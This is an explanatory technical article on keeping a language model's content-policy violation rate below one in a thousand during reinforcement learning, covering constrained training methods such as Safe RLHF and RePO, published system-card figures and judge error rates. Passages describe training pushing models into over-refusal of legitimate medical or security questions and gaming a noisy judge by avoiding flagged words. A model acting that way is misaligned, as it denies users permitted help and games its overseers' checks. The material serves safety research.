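# Keeping a language model's rate of policy violations below a fixed limit during reinforcement learning

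## What a limit of one violation per thousand responses means

A content policy is a developer's written rules about what a language model's responses may not contain, such as harassment or instructions for making a weapon. A response is a violation if a careful human reader would judge that it breaks those rules. No developer can promise zero violations, so a workable requirement has to set a maximum rate, such as one violation per thousand responses (ε = 0.001). Reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a developer improves a model by scoring its outputs, can push the model over this limit because a change that raises the score can also raise the violation rate.

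### How reinforcement learning changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far, so the same prompt can yield different responses. The probability that the model gives response y to prompt x is π(y|x). In each round of reinforcement learning, the training software picks a batch of prompts, samples responses from the current model and gives each response a numerical reward r(x, y). The reward may come from a second model that predicts human preferences, from an automatic check of the answer, or from both. An update then shifts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses slightly more probable and low-reward responses slightly less probable. Textbooks call the model being trained "the policy", but calling it the *policy model* avoids confusion with the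 content policy.

Rewards are imperfect, and unrestrained training on one tends to produce text that scores well and reads badly. Most methods therefore hold the policy model near a reference model, usually a copy from the moment reinforcement learning began. They maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's, and the weight β sets the price of moving.

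This KL penalty does little to preserve earlier safety training when violation rates are small, because a model can stay close to a reference model that rarely breaks the content policy and still break it much more often. If the violation rate goes from p₀ to p, the divergence must be at least p ln(p/p₀) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−p₀)). That minimum is about 0.0002 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) for a doubling from 0.0005 to 0.001, and still only about 0.02 nats for a rise to 0.01, ten times the limit. A training run that visibly changes a model's answers produces a much larger divergence, so the KL penalty alone cannot hold a limit of 0.001.

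Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, scores each response relative to other responses to the same prompt. It samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven responses in a group of eight earn a reward of 1 and one earns 0 because a judge (a classifier or model that labels violations) flagged it. The flagged response gets a score of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each, so the update pushes strongly against the flagged response and mildly towards the others. If all eight rewards are equal, every score is zero and the group has no effect on the update. For a prompt with a violation rate of 0.001, a group of eight contains a violation less than 1% of the time, so training at the limit provides very little signal about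 violations.

### Averaged, per prompt or per conversation

A limit of 0.001 violations per response does not specify which responses it covers. The basic quantity is the per-prompt violation rate p(x), the probability that a response sampled for a fixed prompt x violates the policy. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the elicitation probability of a query.

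The averaged limit applies to the mean of p(x) over a stated distribution of prompts, normally a developer's user traffic. This mean is written p, and "violation rate" on its own refers to it. The per-prompt limit is much stricter because it requires p(x) to be at most 0.001 for every prompt, including one that an attacker wrote to cause a violation. The per-conversation limit allows at most one conversation in a thousand to contain any violations.

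The averaged and per-prompt limits can give opposite verdicts on the same model. Suppose that 1% of prompts are risky and draw a violation 8% of the time, while the other 99% draw one 0.02% of the time. Then

p = 0.01 × 0.08 + 0.99 × 0.0002 = 0.000998.

The model barely meets the averaged limit. On the risky prompts it violates the content policy at 80 times the permitted rate, and those prompts account for four fifths of all violations. The numbers are made up, but the pattern is realistic. Jones and colleagues observe that much of the risk at deployment often comes from the prompts with the largest elicitation probabilities.

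The example also shows how much the average depends on the traffic. If the share of risky prompts grows from 1% to 2%, the average rises to about 0.0018 with no change to the model. A news event or a popular jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) could cause that increase in a day. An averaged limit therefore means little unless the developer also states the distribution of prompts.

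Sampling can test an averaged limit but cannot verify a per-prompt one, because nobody can try every prompt, and prompts similar to a safe one may not be safe. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that ordinary rewording, with no intent to attack, can change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. A testable substitute is worst-query risk, Jones and colleagues' term for the highest per-prompt violation rate among n prompts drawn from the traffic. A developer could also pair the averaged limit with a looser limit on prompts already known to be risky. In the example, a ceiling of 1% on that group would expose the problem at once.

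If each of 20 responses in a conversation independently has a 0.001 chance of being a violation, the conversation contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. To hold the per-conversation rate at 0.001, the rate per response would have to be about 0.00005. The responses are probably not independent, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 counts a test conversation as a success only if the model behaved appropriately throughout. Reviewers noted that the model sometimes relaxed a boundary it had already set. Late turns may well be riskier than early ones, and a test made of single questions would miss that.

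### Scale and repetition

A service that gives a million responses a day exactly at the limit produces about 1,000 violations a day. At a billion responses, the figure is a million. Even a rate a thousand times lower leaves something to find: Angell and colleagues point out that a million queries a day at a rate of one in a million yield one harmful output a day on average. (The chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%.)

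Repeating a prompt also raises the chance of getting at least one violation. For a prompt with per-prompt rate p(x), the probability of at least one violation in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p(x))^k. The table applies this formula to the two groups of prompts in the example and to a prompt exactly at the limit.

| Per-prompt violation rate | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
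| 0.0002 (ordinary prompt) | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 18% |
| 0.001 (prompt at the limit) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.08 (risky prompt) | 8% | 57% | 99.98% | almost 100% |

Putting the averaged rate into the formula gives the wrong result. The average in the example is almost exactly 0.001, which implies a 9.5% chance of at least one violation in 100 tries. For a prompt picked at random from the traffic, the actual chance is about 3%, because most prompts are safer than the average. For someone who already has a risky prompt, a violation is nearly certain. Using the average therefore overstates the danger from ordinary users who press "retry" and badly understates the danger from determined ones.

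When Angell and colleagues took one answer from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to each of 313 harmful questions, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they took 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. In the jailbreak test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), with a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n, and the simulated attacker may change tactics between turns. This test is harsher than the formula, which assumes that the user learns nothing from a refusal.

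### The limit and the confidence that it holds

The limit ε applies to the model's true violation rate. A tester can only estimate this rate by counting violations in a finite sample, and the count depends partly on chance. A model with a true rate of 0.002, double the limit, gives no violations in 1,000 responses about 13.5% of the time. The tester therefore fixes a second number, δ, in advance, often at 0.05, as the highest acceptable probability of passing a model whose rate is above ε. If a model passes with δ at 0.05, the tester can claim that its rate is "at most 0.001, with 95% confidence".

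δ, which is easily confused with the violation limit, describes how often the testing procedure would pass a model that is over that limit. It is not the probability that the particular model being tested is over the limit. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 makes the claim more secure and requires a larger sample, but it doesn't change how many violations users see.

### Rates that developers have published

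Developers report violation rates in system cards, the testing documents that accompany a new model. Most of those rates come from prompts testers picked for their difficulty. OpenAI says in the GPT-6 Astra card that the error rates on its hard set do not represent average traffic.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates violation rates for something close to average traffic. OpenAI took past text-only ChatGPT conversations with its previous model, GPT-5.5, from users who allow the company to use their data. It had the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a new last response for each conversation, and an automatic labeller then marked disallowed content. The forecast was 8.6 violations of the harassment rules per 100,000 turns, or 0.0086%, compared with 0.07% for disallowed sexual content and 0.02% for disallowed responses on mental health.

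Each of these rates is below 0.1%, but a limit on all violations applies to the total across all categories. These three alone add up to 0.0986%, or 0.000986, if no turn falls under two of them. This suggests that a leading model's violation rate on everyday traffic is near the limit of 0.001, and perhaps somewhat above it once the other categories are included. The estimate is rough. OpenAI warns that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour, and the rates in its simulation of GPT-5.5 typically differed from those in the model's real traffic by a factor of 1.2. The card also reports that the rate for sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% between the two models. OpenAI considered this acceptable, but the rise alone equals a fifth of the limit.

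Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.1 measure something different and look far worse, because its testers used only prompts that were harmful or clearly against its usage policy. The prompts covered 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), 94.67% of responses were harmless, with a stated margin of 0.73 percentage points. The remaining 5.33% is 53 times the limit, and the margin alone is seven times the limit. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, where a system prompt includes safety instructions, 99.53% of responses were harmless, leaving 0.47%.

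These prompts correspond to the risky 1% in the worked example. If such requests made up 1% of traffic, a rate of 5.33% on them would add only about 0.0005 to the average, so the figures show a breach only if the limit applies to harmful prompts separately. The rates in the two settings differed elevenfold even though the model's parameters were the same, so a violation rate depends on the model's instructions as well as its parameters.

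The 5.33% depends partly on how strictly the responses were graded. In one case, the model declined to name a drug dose for injection and then described how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately grades conservatively and counted many such responses as failures, but a content policy that permits advice on reducing harm might allow them. The share of responses that a judge flags (the flagged rate) is therefore only an estimate of the violation rate, and with a limit of 0.001, a modest difference in strictness can determine whether a model passes.

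### Refusing too much

A model that refuses every request is useless, but its violation rate is zero, so it meets any limit, however the limit is interpreted. The problem is harder to spot when a model refuses only some requests. In the worked example, a model that refused the whole risky 1% would bring the average down to about 0.0002. With a million prompts a day, it would refuse 10,000 to prevent 800 violations. The other 9,200 responses would not have broken the content policy, and some of them would have helped people with legitimate questions about medicines, security or history.

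Reinforcement learning will find this solution if the reward penalizes refusal too lightly, so a developer has to measure over-refusal, the refusal of requests that the content policy allows, alongside the violation rate. Anthropic tests for it with harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, drawn from the same policy areas and languages as the harmful ones. Fable 5.1 refused none of them without a system prompt and 0.34% on claude.ai, so the system prompt that sharply reduced harmful responses added few refusals of harmless prompts. A model that over-refuses more does not always give fewer harmful responses. On claude.ai, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 refused 1.54% of harmless prompts and still gave slightly more harmful responses than Fable 5.1.

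OpenAI likewise plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both over the GPT-5.6 models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an independent index that also scores the two together. It is easy to improve on one alone. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in tests of security work by AI agents, the model helped with benign and dual-use tasks at the highest rate of the models compared, and refused malicious ones at the lowest.

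## Writing the limit as a training constraint

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using averages of numbers attached to sampled responses. To enforce a limit on a probability, a developer has to rewrite it as a limit on an average, which takes one step. Let v(x, y) equal 1 if response y to prompt x is a violation and 0 otherwise. A function of this kind is an indicator, and its expected value is

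E[v(x, y)] = 1 · P(violation) + 0 · P(no violation) = p.

The violation rate is therefore the average of v. With a limit of 0.001, the training problem is to

maximise average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[v(x, y)] ≤ 0.001.

This is a chance constraint, a requirement that an unwanted event have at most a stated probability.

The indicator jumps from 0 to 1 with nothing in between, so an optimiser has no slope to follow. That is a serious obstacle in supervised training. It matters less in reinforcement learning, which changes the probabilities of responses, because p varies smoothly with those probabilities. The gradient of p with respect to the model's parameters is

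∇p = E[v(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x)],

and training software can estimate it from sampled responses and their 0/1 labels. Every response with v = 0 drops out of this average, so at a rate of 0.001, 999 responses in 1,000 contribute nothing to the estimate.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

The theory behind this problem, that of constrained Markov decision processes, is older than language models. In a Markov decision process, an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds cost functions, each with its own threshold. The best solution has the highest expected total reward that can be achieved while keeping each expected total cost within its threshold.

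A language model fits this framework in two ways. The state can be the text so far and the action the next token, or the state can be the prompt and the action the whole response, which ends the episode. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of human preferences, traditionally uses the one-response form. The episode then has only one step, so if the cost is v and the threshold is ε, the expected total cost is p and the constraint is exactly the averaged limit.

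Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) derived the equivalent for video-game characters that take many steps in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The expected sum of an indicator cost is the probability of the behaviour at a given step, multiplied by a constant that depends on episode length. Dividing the threshold by that constant turns it into a rate, so a designer can write "avoid the lava 99% of the time" without trial runs to find the right scale. When they instead guessed fixed weights for three such requirements, none of the 343 combinations produced a character that met them all and did its main task well.

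Work on robots and control systems usually treats chance constraints as harder than limits on expected cost. Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024) warn in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that expected cost may not reliably indicate safe behaviour, but add that chance constraints bring their own challenges. Much of the difficulty comes from events that depend on a whole sequence of steps. That difficulty disappears in the one-response form because the judge reads the complete response before labelling it.

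Charging a cost of 1 for every violation limits the expected number of violations per conversation. This number is never lower than the probability that a conversation contains at least one violation, and it can be much higher. If one conversation in 1,000 contains five violations and the others contain none, the probability is 0.001 but the expected number is 0.005. Keeping the expected number below a per-conversation limit therefore keeps the probability below it too, but is stricter than necessary. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same relation for robots, where a suitable limit on cumulative cost implies the probability limit but is not equivalent to it.

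They do become equivalent if training counts only the first violation in each conversation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses this kind of counting to prove that a chance-constrained problem is a constrained Markov decision process whose threshold is the allowed failure probability. Many algorithms use discounting for long interactions, which makes the constraint differ from the limit again. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) models a conversation as an endless, discounted sequence. With a discount factor of 0.9 per turn, a violation in the tenth turn would count 39% as much as one in the first, although late turns may be riskier.

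A constraint also gives no extra reward for going further below the limit. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) added indicator costs to GRPO and tested them first on an agent crossing a small grid, with limits of 1% each on stepping into lava and letting its battery run low. During training the rates rose towards their limits, as intended, because the agent accepted more violations to reach the goal more often. A language model trained with a limit of exactly 0.001 may likewise settle at that rate, which leaves no margin for a judge's errors or a change in traffic.

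Training can fail to meet a constraint even when the constraint is written correctly. Girgis and colleagues later trained a driving model with three billion parameters under limits of 1% each on at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. On difficult real scenes, the violation rates were 4.3%, 7.2% and 1.1%. On synthetic scenes that required the model to recover from mistakes, all three were above 10%. The test scenes were deliberately harder than ordinary driving, which explains some of the excess. Even so, the 1% limits were ten times looser than a limit of 0.001 (0.1%).

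### Safe RLHF and the mean harm score

Most constrained training of language models limits something other than the violation rate. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach that later work followed. Crowdworkers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and separately ranked pairs of responses by harmlessness and by helpfulness. The researchers used the safety labels and harmlessness rankings to train a model that assigns a cost C(x, y) to each response y to a prompt x. The cost is meant to be positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

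Dai and colleagues first wrote down the constraint they wanted, which was C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every response. Judging that reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee this, they replaced it with a constraint on the mean:

maximise E[R(x, y)], subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where R is the learned helpfulness score and d is an offset that the developer chooses. They introduced d to control the probability of harmful responses, but gave no formula connecting the two. A multiplier that training adjusts enforces the constraint.

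Their main experiment took Alpaca-7B, an early open model, through three rounds of training. Each round collected new labels, retrained both scoring models and then ran reinforcement learning. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful responses. On evaluation prompts chosen largely to test safety, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human raters also found the final model more helpful, by 364 Elo points (a rating computed from pairwise wins), so blanket refusal cannot explain the improvement.

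That was a large reduction, but nobody chose 2.45% in advance, and it is more than 24 times 0.001. The same constraint would have produced a different rate with a different offset or scores on a different scale. Recent papers still use this form of constraint. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the "standard constrained RLHF objective", and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies a similar limit when steering the output of a trained model.

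### Safety compensation

Suppose a model gives two responses, with harm scores of −10 and +5. The mean is −2.5, so the model satisfies a constraint that the mean be at most zero, even though one of the two responses is harmful. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this problem safety compensation, because the negative scores of very safe responses offset the positive scores of unsafe ones. The example comes from their paper *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024; NeurIPS 2025).

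If every safe response scored −10 and every unsafe one +5, the mean score would not exceed zero unless more than two thirds of responses were unsafe. In principle, the offset d could correct this. With those scores, a violation rate of 0.1% gives a mean of −9.985, so the developer would set d to 9.985. But if training then moved the safe responses from −10 to −10.1, the same constraint would permit a violation rate of 0.76%, more than seven times the limit. The developer would have to reset d whenever the scores drifted, which would require measuring the violation rate directly.

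Peng and colleagues observed the effect in training. They started from a model whose mean harm score on the training prompts was already below zero, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Safe RLHF did not make the model safer because the constraint was already met. When they applied Safe RLHF to Llama-3.2-3B, the mean score on test prompts fell to −6.92, far below the threshold, but 23% of responses still scored as unsafe.

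Chittepu and colleagues train under a pessimistic version of the mean constraint, then test the model on held-out data. Their method returns the model only if an upper confidence bound on its mean harm score is low enough, and otherwise reports "No Solution Found". A model that passes probably has a low mean score, but it can still give many harmful responses. Replacing the learned score with v would test the violation rate itself, but their t-test would fail when violations are rare. If a sample contained no violations, its standard deviation would be zero, so the upper bound on the violation rate would be zero even for a small sample.

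### What a limit on the mean can guarantee

A mean does bound the violation rate if the harm score cannot be negative. Let the score s(x, y) lie between 0 and 1, and count a response as a violation when s is at least 0.5. Then s ≥ 0.5 · v for every response: a violation scores at least 0.5, and anything else scores at least 0. Taking averages on both sides gives E[s] ≥ 0.5p, or

p ≤ E[s] / 0.5 = 2 · E[s].

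If a response counts as a violation when its score is at least 0.5, Markov's inequality limits the violation rate to at most twice the mean score. To guarantee a violation rate of at most 0.001 this way, training has to hold the mean score at or below 0.0005. A mean of 0.05 guarantees only that no more than 10% of responses are violations.

No better guarantee is possible without more information about the scores. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove that a non-negative score can exceed a threshold τ with probability α while its mean stays under a given ceiling, as long as α · τ is below that ceiling. In the example, a model can come arbitrarily close to the bound if its violations all score just over 0.5 and its other responses all score 0.

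The ceiling is hard to meet because harmless responses count towards the mean. If a judge gives 0.01 to every harmless response, such as a cake recipe, the mean is 20 times the ceiling even if the model commits no violations. Training would then mostly lower the scores of harmless responses. If s is instead an accurate probability that the response is a violation, its mean equals p, and the ceiling can be 0.001 itself. This requires the judge to be accurate about probabilities far below 1%.

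Entesari and Fazlyab built a chance constraint into supervised fine-tuning, where the missing slope of the indicator does matter. They trained models of four to nine billion parameters on tasks in which half the examples were harmful, and used 5,000 safe prompt-response pairs to protect earlier safety training. For each pair, Δ is the fall in the log-probability that the model gives to the safe response. The constraint allows Δ to exceed 0.1 nats on at most 5% of pairs. In place of the indicator they used a ramp that is never smaller than it:

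max(1 + 10(Δ − 0.1), 0).

This simplifies to 10 · max(Δ, 0), so the constraint in effect limits the average of the positive falls, and the guarantee follows from Markov's inequality. At a 5% limit, that average may reach 0.005 nats. At 0.1%, it could reach only 0.0001 nats, equivalent to a 0.01% fall in the probability of a whole response. The method consistently outperformed earlier defences at the 5% limit, but at 0.1% the same ramp would leave fine-tuning very little freedom. The method also controls how far the model drifts on fixed examples, which is only indirectly related to how often the model's own responses break the content policy.

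### RePO

Peng and colleagues' remedy for safety compensation is Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO). It keeps the learned harm score but discards the negative part:

C⁺(x, y) = max(C(x, y), 0).

A very safe response now scores 0, the same as a barely safe one, so it cannot offset a harmful response. In the two-response example, the mean rises from −2.5 to +2.5. RePO requires the mean of C⁺ to be zero. No rectified score is negative, so the mean is zero only if every response the model might give to every prompt has a harm score of zero or less.

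In each training step, the software samples a batch of responses and divides it into safe and unsafe ones. For the safe responses, the update pursues helpfulness alone. For the unsafe ones, it pursues

(helpfulness − λ · harm) / (1 + λ),

so a larger penalty λ gives more of the update to reducing harm. The software then raises λ in proportion to the batch's mean rectified score. Unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF, λ never falls. It stops rising only when the batch contains no unsafe responses or when λ reaches a cap, which Peng and colleagues set at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama-3.2-3B.

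They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a method that trains directly on preference data for helpfulness and safety in turn. The table shows what share of the responses to test prompts had a harm score above zero.

| Starting model | Before training | SACPO | Safe RLHF | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 56.0% | 19.3% | 9.4% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.4% | 46.3% | 23.3% | 8.5% |

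RePO also slightly raised the average helpfulness score of both models, while Safe RLHF lowered it. However, the model that scored harm in this test had also supplied the training signal, so the test favours any method that optimises that signal hard. In a separate evaluation, mostly on other sets of prompts, GPT-4o judged 28% of the RePO-trained Alpaca's responses and 31% of the RePO-trained Llama's unsafe. Harder prompts, a stricter judge and overfitting to the training score could all have contributed to these higher rates.

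The best of these figures, 3.9%, is still 39 times the limit of 0.001. RePO also doesn't let the developer choose a target rate. Its target is zero violations on every prompt, which a language model cannot reach exactly because it gives almost every possible string of tokens some small probability. The final rate therefore depends on the cap on λ, the length of training and the strength of the competing reward, and the developer can find it only by measuring.

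The zero target also violates Slater's condition, which the standard theory of adjustable multipliers assumes. The condition requires that some model satisfy the constraint with room to spare, but no model can have a mean rectified score below zero. Peng and colleagues give this as a reason for using a penalty that only rises. A limit of 0.001 on the average of v does leave room, since a model that refuses everything stays below it.

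A developer could relax RePO's requirement and allow a small positive mean, but that would not set a fixed limit on the violation rate either. A violation can have a rectified score barely above zero, so many mild violations could add as much to the mean as one grave violation. Replacing C⁺ with v makes the threshold a rate again, but it treats mild and grave violations alike. A developer could recover the distinction by setting a separate limit for each category of violation.

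Zero is also the only target at which the averaged and per-prompt limits are equivalent. Any positive per-prompt limit needs a separate constraint for each prompt. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) takes this approach in supervised fine-tuning, with a multiplier for every training example. Supervised fine-tuning can compute the loss on each example directly, but reinforcement learning would have to estimate each prompt's violation rate from repeated samples. At a limit of 0.001, this would take thousands of responses per prompt.

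### From a limit on traffic to a limit on the training mixture

The prompts used in training rarely resemble those a service receives from its users. Dai and colleagues changed their prompt mixture in every round and added prompts that had elicited harmful responses from the previous model, so the mean harm score in their batches did not measure the average over ordinary use. A violation rate limit of 0.001 set for a service's traffic does not apply directly to such a mixture.

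To convert it, the developer divides prompts into groups, which statisticians call strata. Suppose group k makes up a share w_k of the traffic and m_k of the training prompts, and has a violation rate p_k. The rate over traffic is Σ w_k · p_k, while the rate in training is Σ m_k · p_k. If each violation in training counts as w_k / m_k instead of 1, the training average becomes

Σ m_k · (w_k / m_k) · p_k = Σ w_k · p_k = p.

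The constraint is then that this weighted average be at most 0.001, and it works for any mixture that includes every group.

In the earlier example, 1% of the traffic was risky and ordinary prompts drew a violation 0.02% of the time. The risky prompts may use whatever part of the limit the ordinary ones leave over:

(0.001 − 0.99 × 0.0002) / 0.01 = 0.0802.

A limit of 0.1% over traffic thus becomes a limit of about 8% on risky prompts. The table shows the unweighted violation rate that corresponds to the limit in different training mixtures, if the rate on ordinary prompts stays at 0.02%.

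| Risky share of training prompts | Equivalent violation rate in training | Expected violations in a batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (same as traffic) | 0.10% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.82% | 4.2 |
| 50% | 4.02% | 20.6 |
| 100% | 8.02% | 41.1 |

Training on a larger share of risky prompts makes the limit much easier to work with, because a batch that matches the traffic usually contains at most one violation, while a batch split evenly between risky and other prompts contains about 20.

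The unweighted rates in the table are safe to use only while the violation rate on ordinary prompts stays at 0.02%. Suppose the developer trains on an even mixture with a single limit of 4.02%, and the model ends up with a violation rate of 6% on risky prompts and 2% on ordinary ones. The training average is 4%, which is within the limit. Over traffic, however, the rate is 0.01 × 0.06 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.04%, about 20 times the limit on traffic. This is another case of safety compensation, here between groups of prompts.

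Weighting prevents this error but makes the estimate noisy. In an even mixture, a violation on a risky prompt counts as 0.02 and one on an ordinary prompt as 1.98. In a batch of 512, just one violation on an ordinary prompt raises the weighted average to almost four times the limit. Separate limits for the two groups are easier to interpret and let the developer decide how to divide the allowance. Holding risky prompts to 1%, for example, would leave 0.09% for ordinary ones. The limit on ordinary prompts is still as hard to check as the original limit, so adding risky prompts solves the problem only for risky prompts.

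The conversion also depends on accurate traffic shares. If risky prompts make up 2% of traffic instead of 1%, the limit on their violation rate falls from 8% to 4%. A developer who knows only that the share is between 0.5% and 3% would have to plan for 3%, which lowers the limit to 2.7%.

Correct shares are not enough if the prompts within a group differ between training and use. Prompts that researchers write to defeat a model may cause violations much more often than ordinary users' risky prompts, or may not include the kinds that users send. No weight can correct for a type of prompt absent from training, such as a jailbreak that appears after release. When the traffic changes, the developer has to re-estimate the shares and recalculate the limits, and a model that met the old limits may need further training.

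## The judge that decides what counts as a violation

The training constraint requires a label v(x, y) for every sampled response. A training run can produce millions of responses, and people can read only a small fraction of them, so a judge, usually another language model, labels the rest. The judge takes the prompt and the response and returns either a verdict or a score that software compares with a threshold.

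*Latent Safety Probes* (2026) uses two common designs. A guard classifier is a model built for moderation, and its score is the probability it assigns to the "unsafe" token. A generative judge is a general-purpose model given written instructions to deliver a verdict. Some judges receive only the prompt. They can screen requests but cannot label violations, because their input is the same whether the response is a refusal or a harmful answer.

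A judge can also return more than one score. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a group of language models rates each response from 0 to 2 on two scales, one for how far it treats a harmful act as acceptable and one for how far it helps someone carry out the act. A response that condemns a crime and then gives usable instructions for it scores 0 on the first scale and 2 on the second. Separate rules for each category of harm turn the scores into a verdict, so a developer can change what counts as a violation without rewriting the scoring instructions.

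A judge can miss a violation or flag a harmless response. Its catch rate is the share of violations it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless responses it flags. A stricter threshold raises both rates.

### Why most flags are false when violations are rare

Suppose the violation rate is exactly 0.001 and the judge catches 90% of violations, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a million responses, the expected counts are:

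| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless responses | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The flagged rate is 1.09%, almost 11 times the violation rate, and only 8% of flagged responses are violations. A batch of 512 responses would contain between five and six flags on average, and about 63% of batches would contain no correct flags. A penalty on flagged responses would therefore fall on harmless responses 11 times as often as on violations.

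If the developer sets a target of 0.1% for the flagged rate, the model cannot meet it just by avoiding violations, because the judge would still flag 1% of the responses from a model with no violations. Training also has to change harmless responses until the judge flags fewer than one in a thousand of them, for example by making the model refuse medical questions or avoid words the judge tends to flag. A multiplier that rises whenever the flagged rate exceeds the target would keep strengthening the incentive for these changes.

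Setting the target at 1.09% instead would work only if the false-alarm rate stayed very stable. If the violation rate doubled to 0.2% while the false-alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.9%, the flagged rate would fall to 1.08%, and the model would appear slightly safer.

Violations are more common on risky prompts, so the same judge's flags would be correct more often if its false-alarm rate didn't change. At a violation rate of 8%, 89% of its flags would be correct. But its false-alarm rate would probably be higher on risky prompts, because harmless answers about drugs or weapons resemble violations more than recipes do. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, only 44% of its flags would be correct.

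### Measured error rates

Published audits, in which people check a judge's labels, often report higher false-alarm rates than the 1% in the example. Maple and colleagues found that their judge missed 16.4% of violations and flagged 37.9% of safe responses. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) audited Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge of AI agents that answered each of 855 requests with and without stored memories. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two people labelled 185 responses to harmful requests, and their agreement statistics imply that about 15 were violations. The two judges under test each missed one violation. One flagged six harmless responses and the other flagged seven.

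*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) gives a miss rate of 9.6% and a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, but both figures are shares of all 270 audited responses. The judge missed 26 of about 195 violations and flagged 10 of about 75 harmless responses, so the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are both about 13%.

| Audit | Violations missed | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues | 16.4% | 37.9% |
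| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | about 13% | about 13% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memories | 1.1% | 16.5% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, without memories | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* | about 7% | about 4% |

Even the lowest of these false-alarm rates is about 40 times the limit. But these audits mostly used difficult material, and false-alarm rates depend heavily on the material. Maple and colleagues report an unsafe rate of only 11.08% for prompts without jailbreaks. The share of responses a judge flags cannot be lower than both its catch rate and its false-alarm rate on those responses, so either the 37.9% comes from an unusually hard selection or the benchmark corrected its results for false alarms.

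The same reasoning gives an encouraging bound on the false-alarm rate for ordinary traffic. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol put harassment violations at 8.6 per 100,000 turns, using an automatic labeller. If that is an uncorrected flagged rate, the labeller's false-alarm rate for harassment on that traffic is at most about 0.009%. When the true violation rate is at the limit, a judge with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% and a catch rate of 90% would have a flagged rate of almost exactly 0.001, and 90% of its flags would be real. The arithmetic in the example therefore doesn't apply to all judges. But a low flagged rate doesn't limit the number of missed violations, which can be large.

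In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), people checked 100 responses that GPT-4o-mini had flagged and 100 that it had passed. One of the flagged responses was harmless, while 13 of the passed responses were violations. The paper describes its harm rates as mild underestimates. But if 13% of all passed responses were violations, a flagged rate of 10% would correspond to a true rate of about 22%.

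### When people disagree

These audits use human judgement as the reference standard, but human judgement also varies. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two safety experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reached 0.692. The annotators in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* reached 0.963 and disagreed about one response in 183, a disagreement rate of 0.5%, which is five times the limit.

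Some apparent judge errors are mistakes by the human labellers. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers rechecked 84 responses on which a judge and a human labeller disagreed, without seeing either verdict. They reversed the human label in 18 cases. Of the 74 supposed misses, 16 were not violations, and 2 of the 10 supposed false alarms were violations. Because they rechecked only disagreements, any response that both the judge and the labeller got wrong kept its wrong label.

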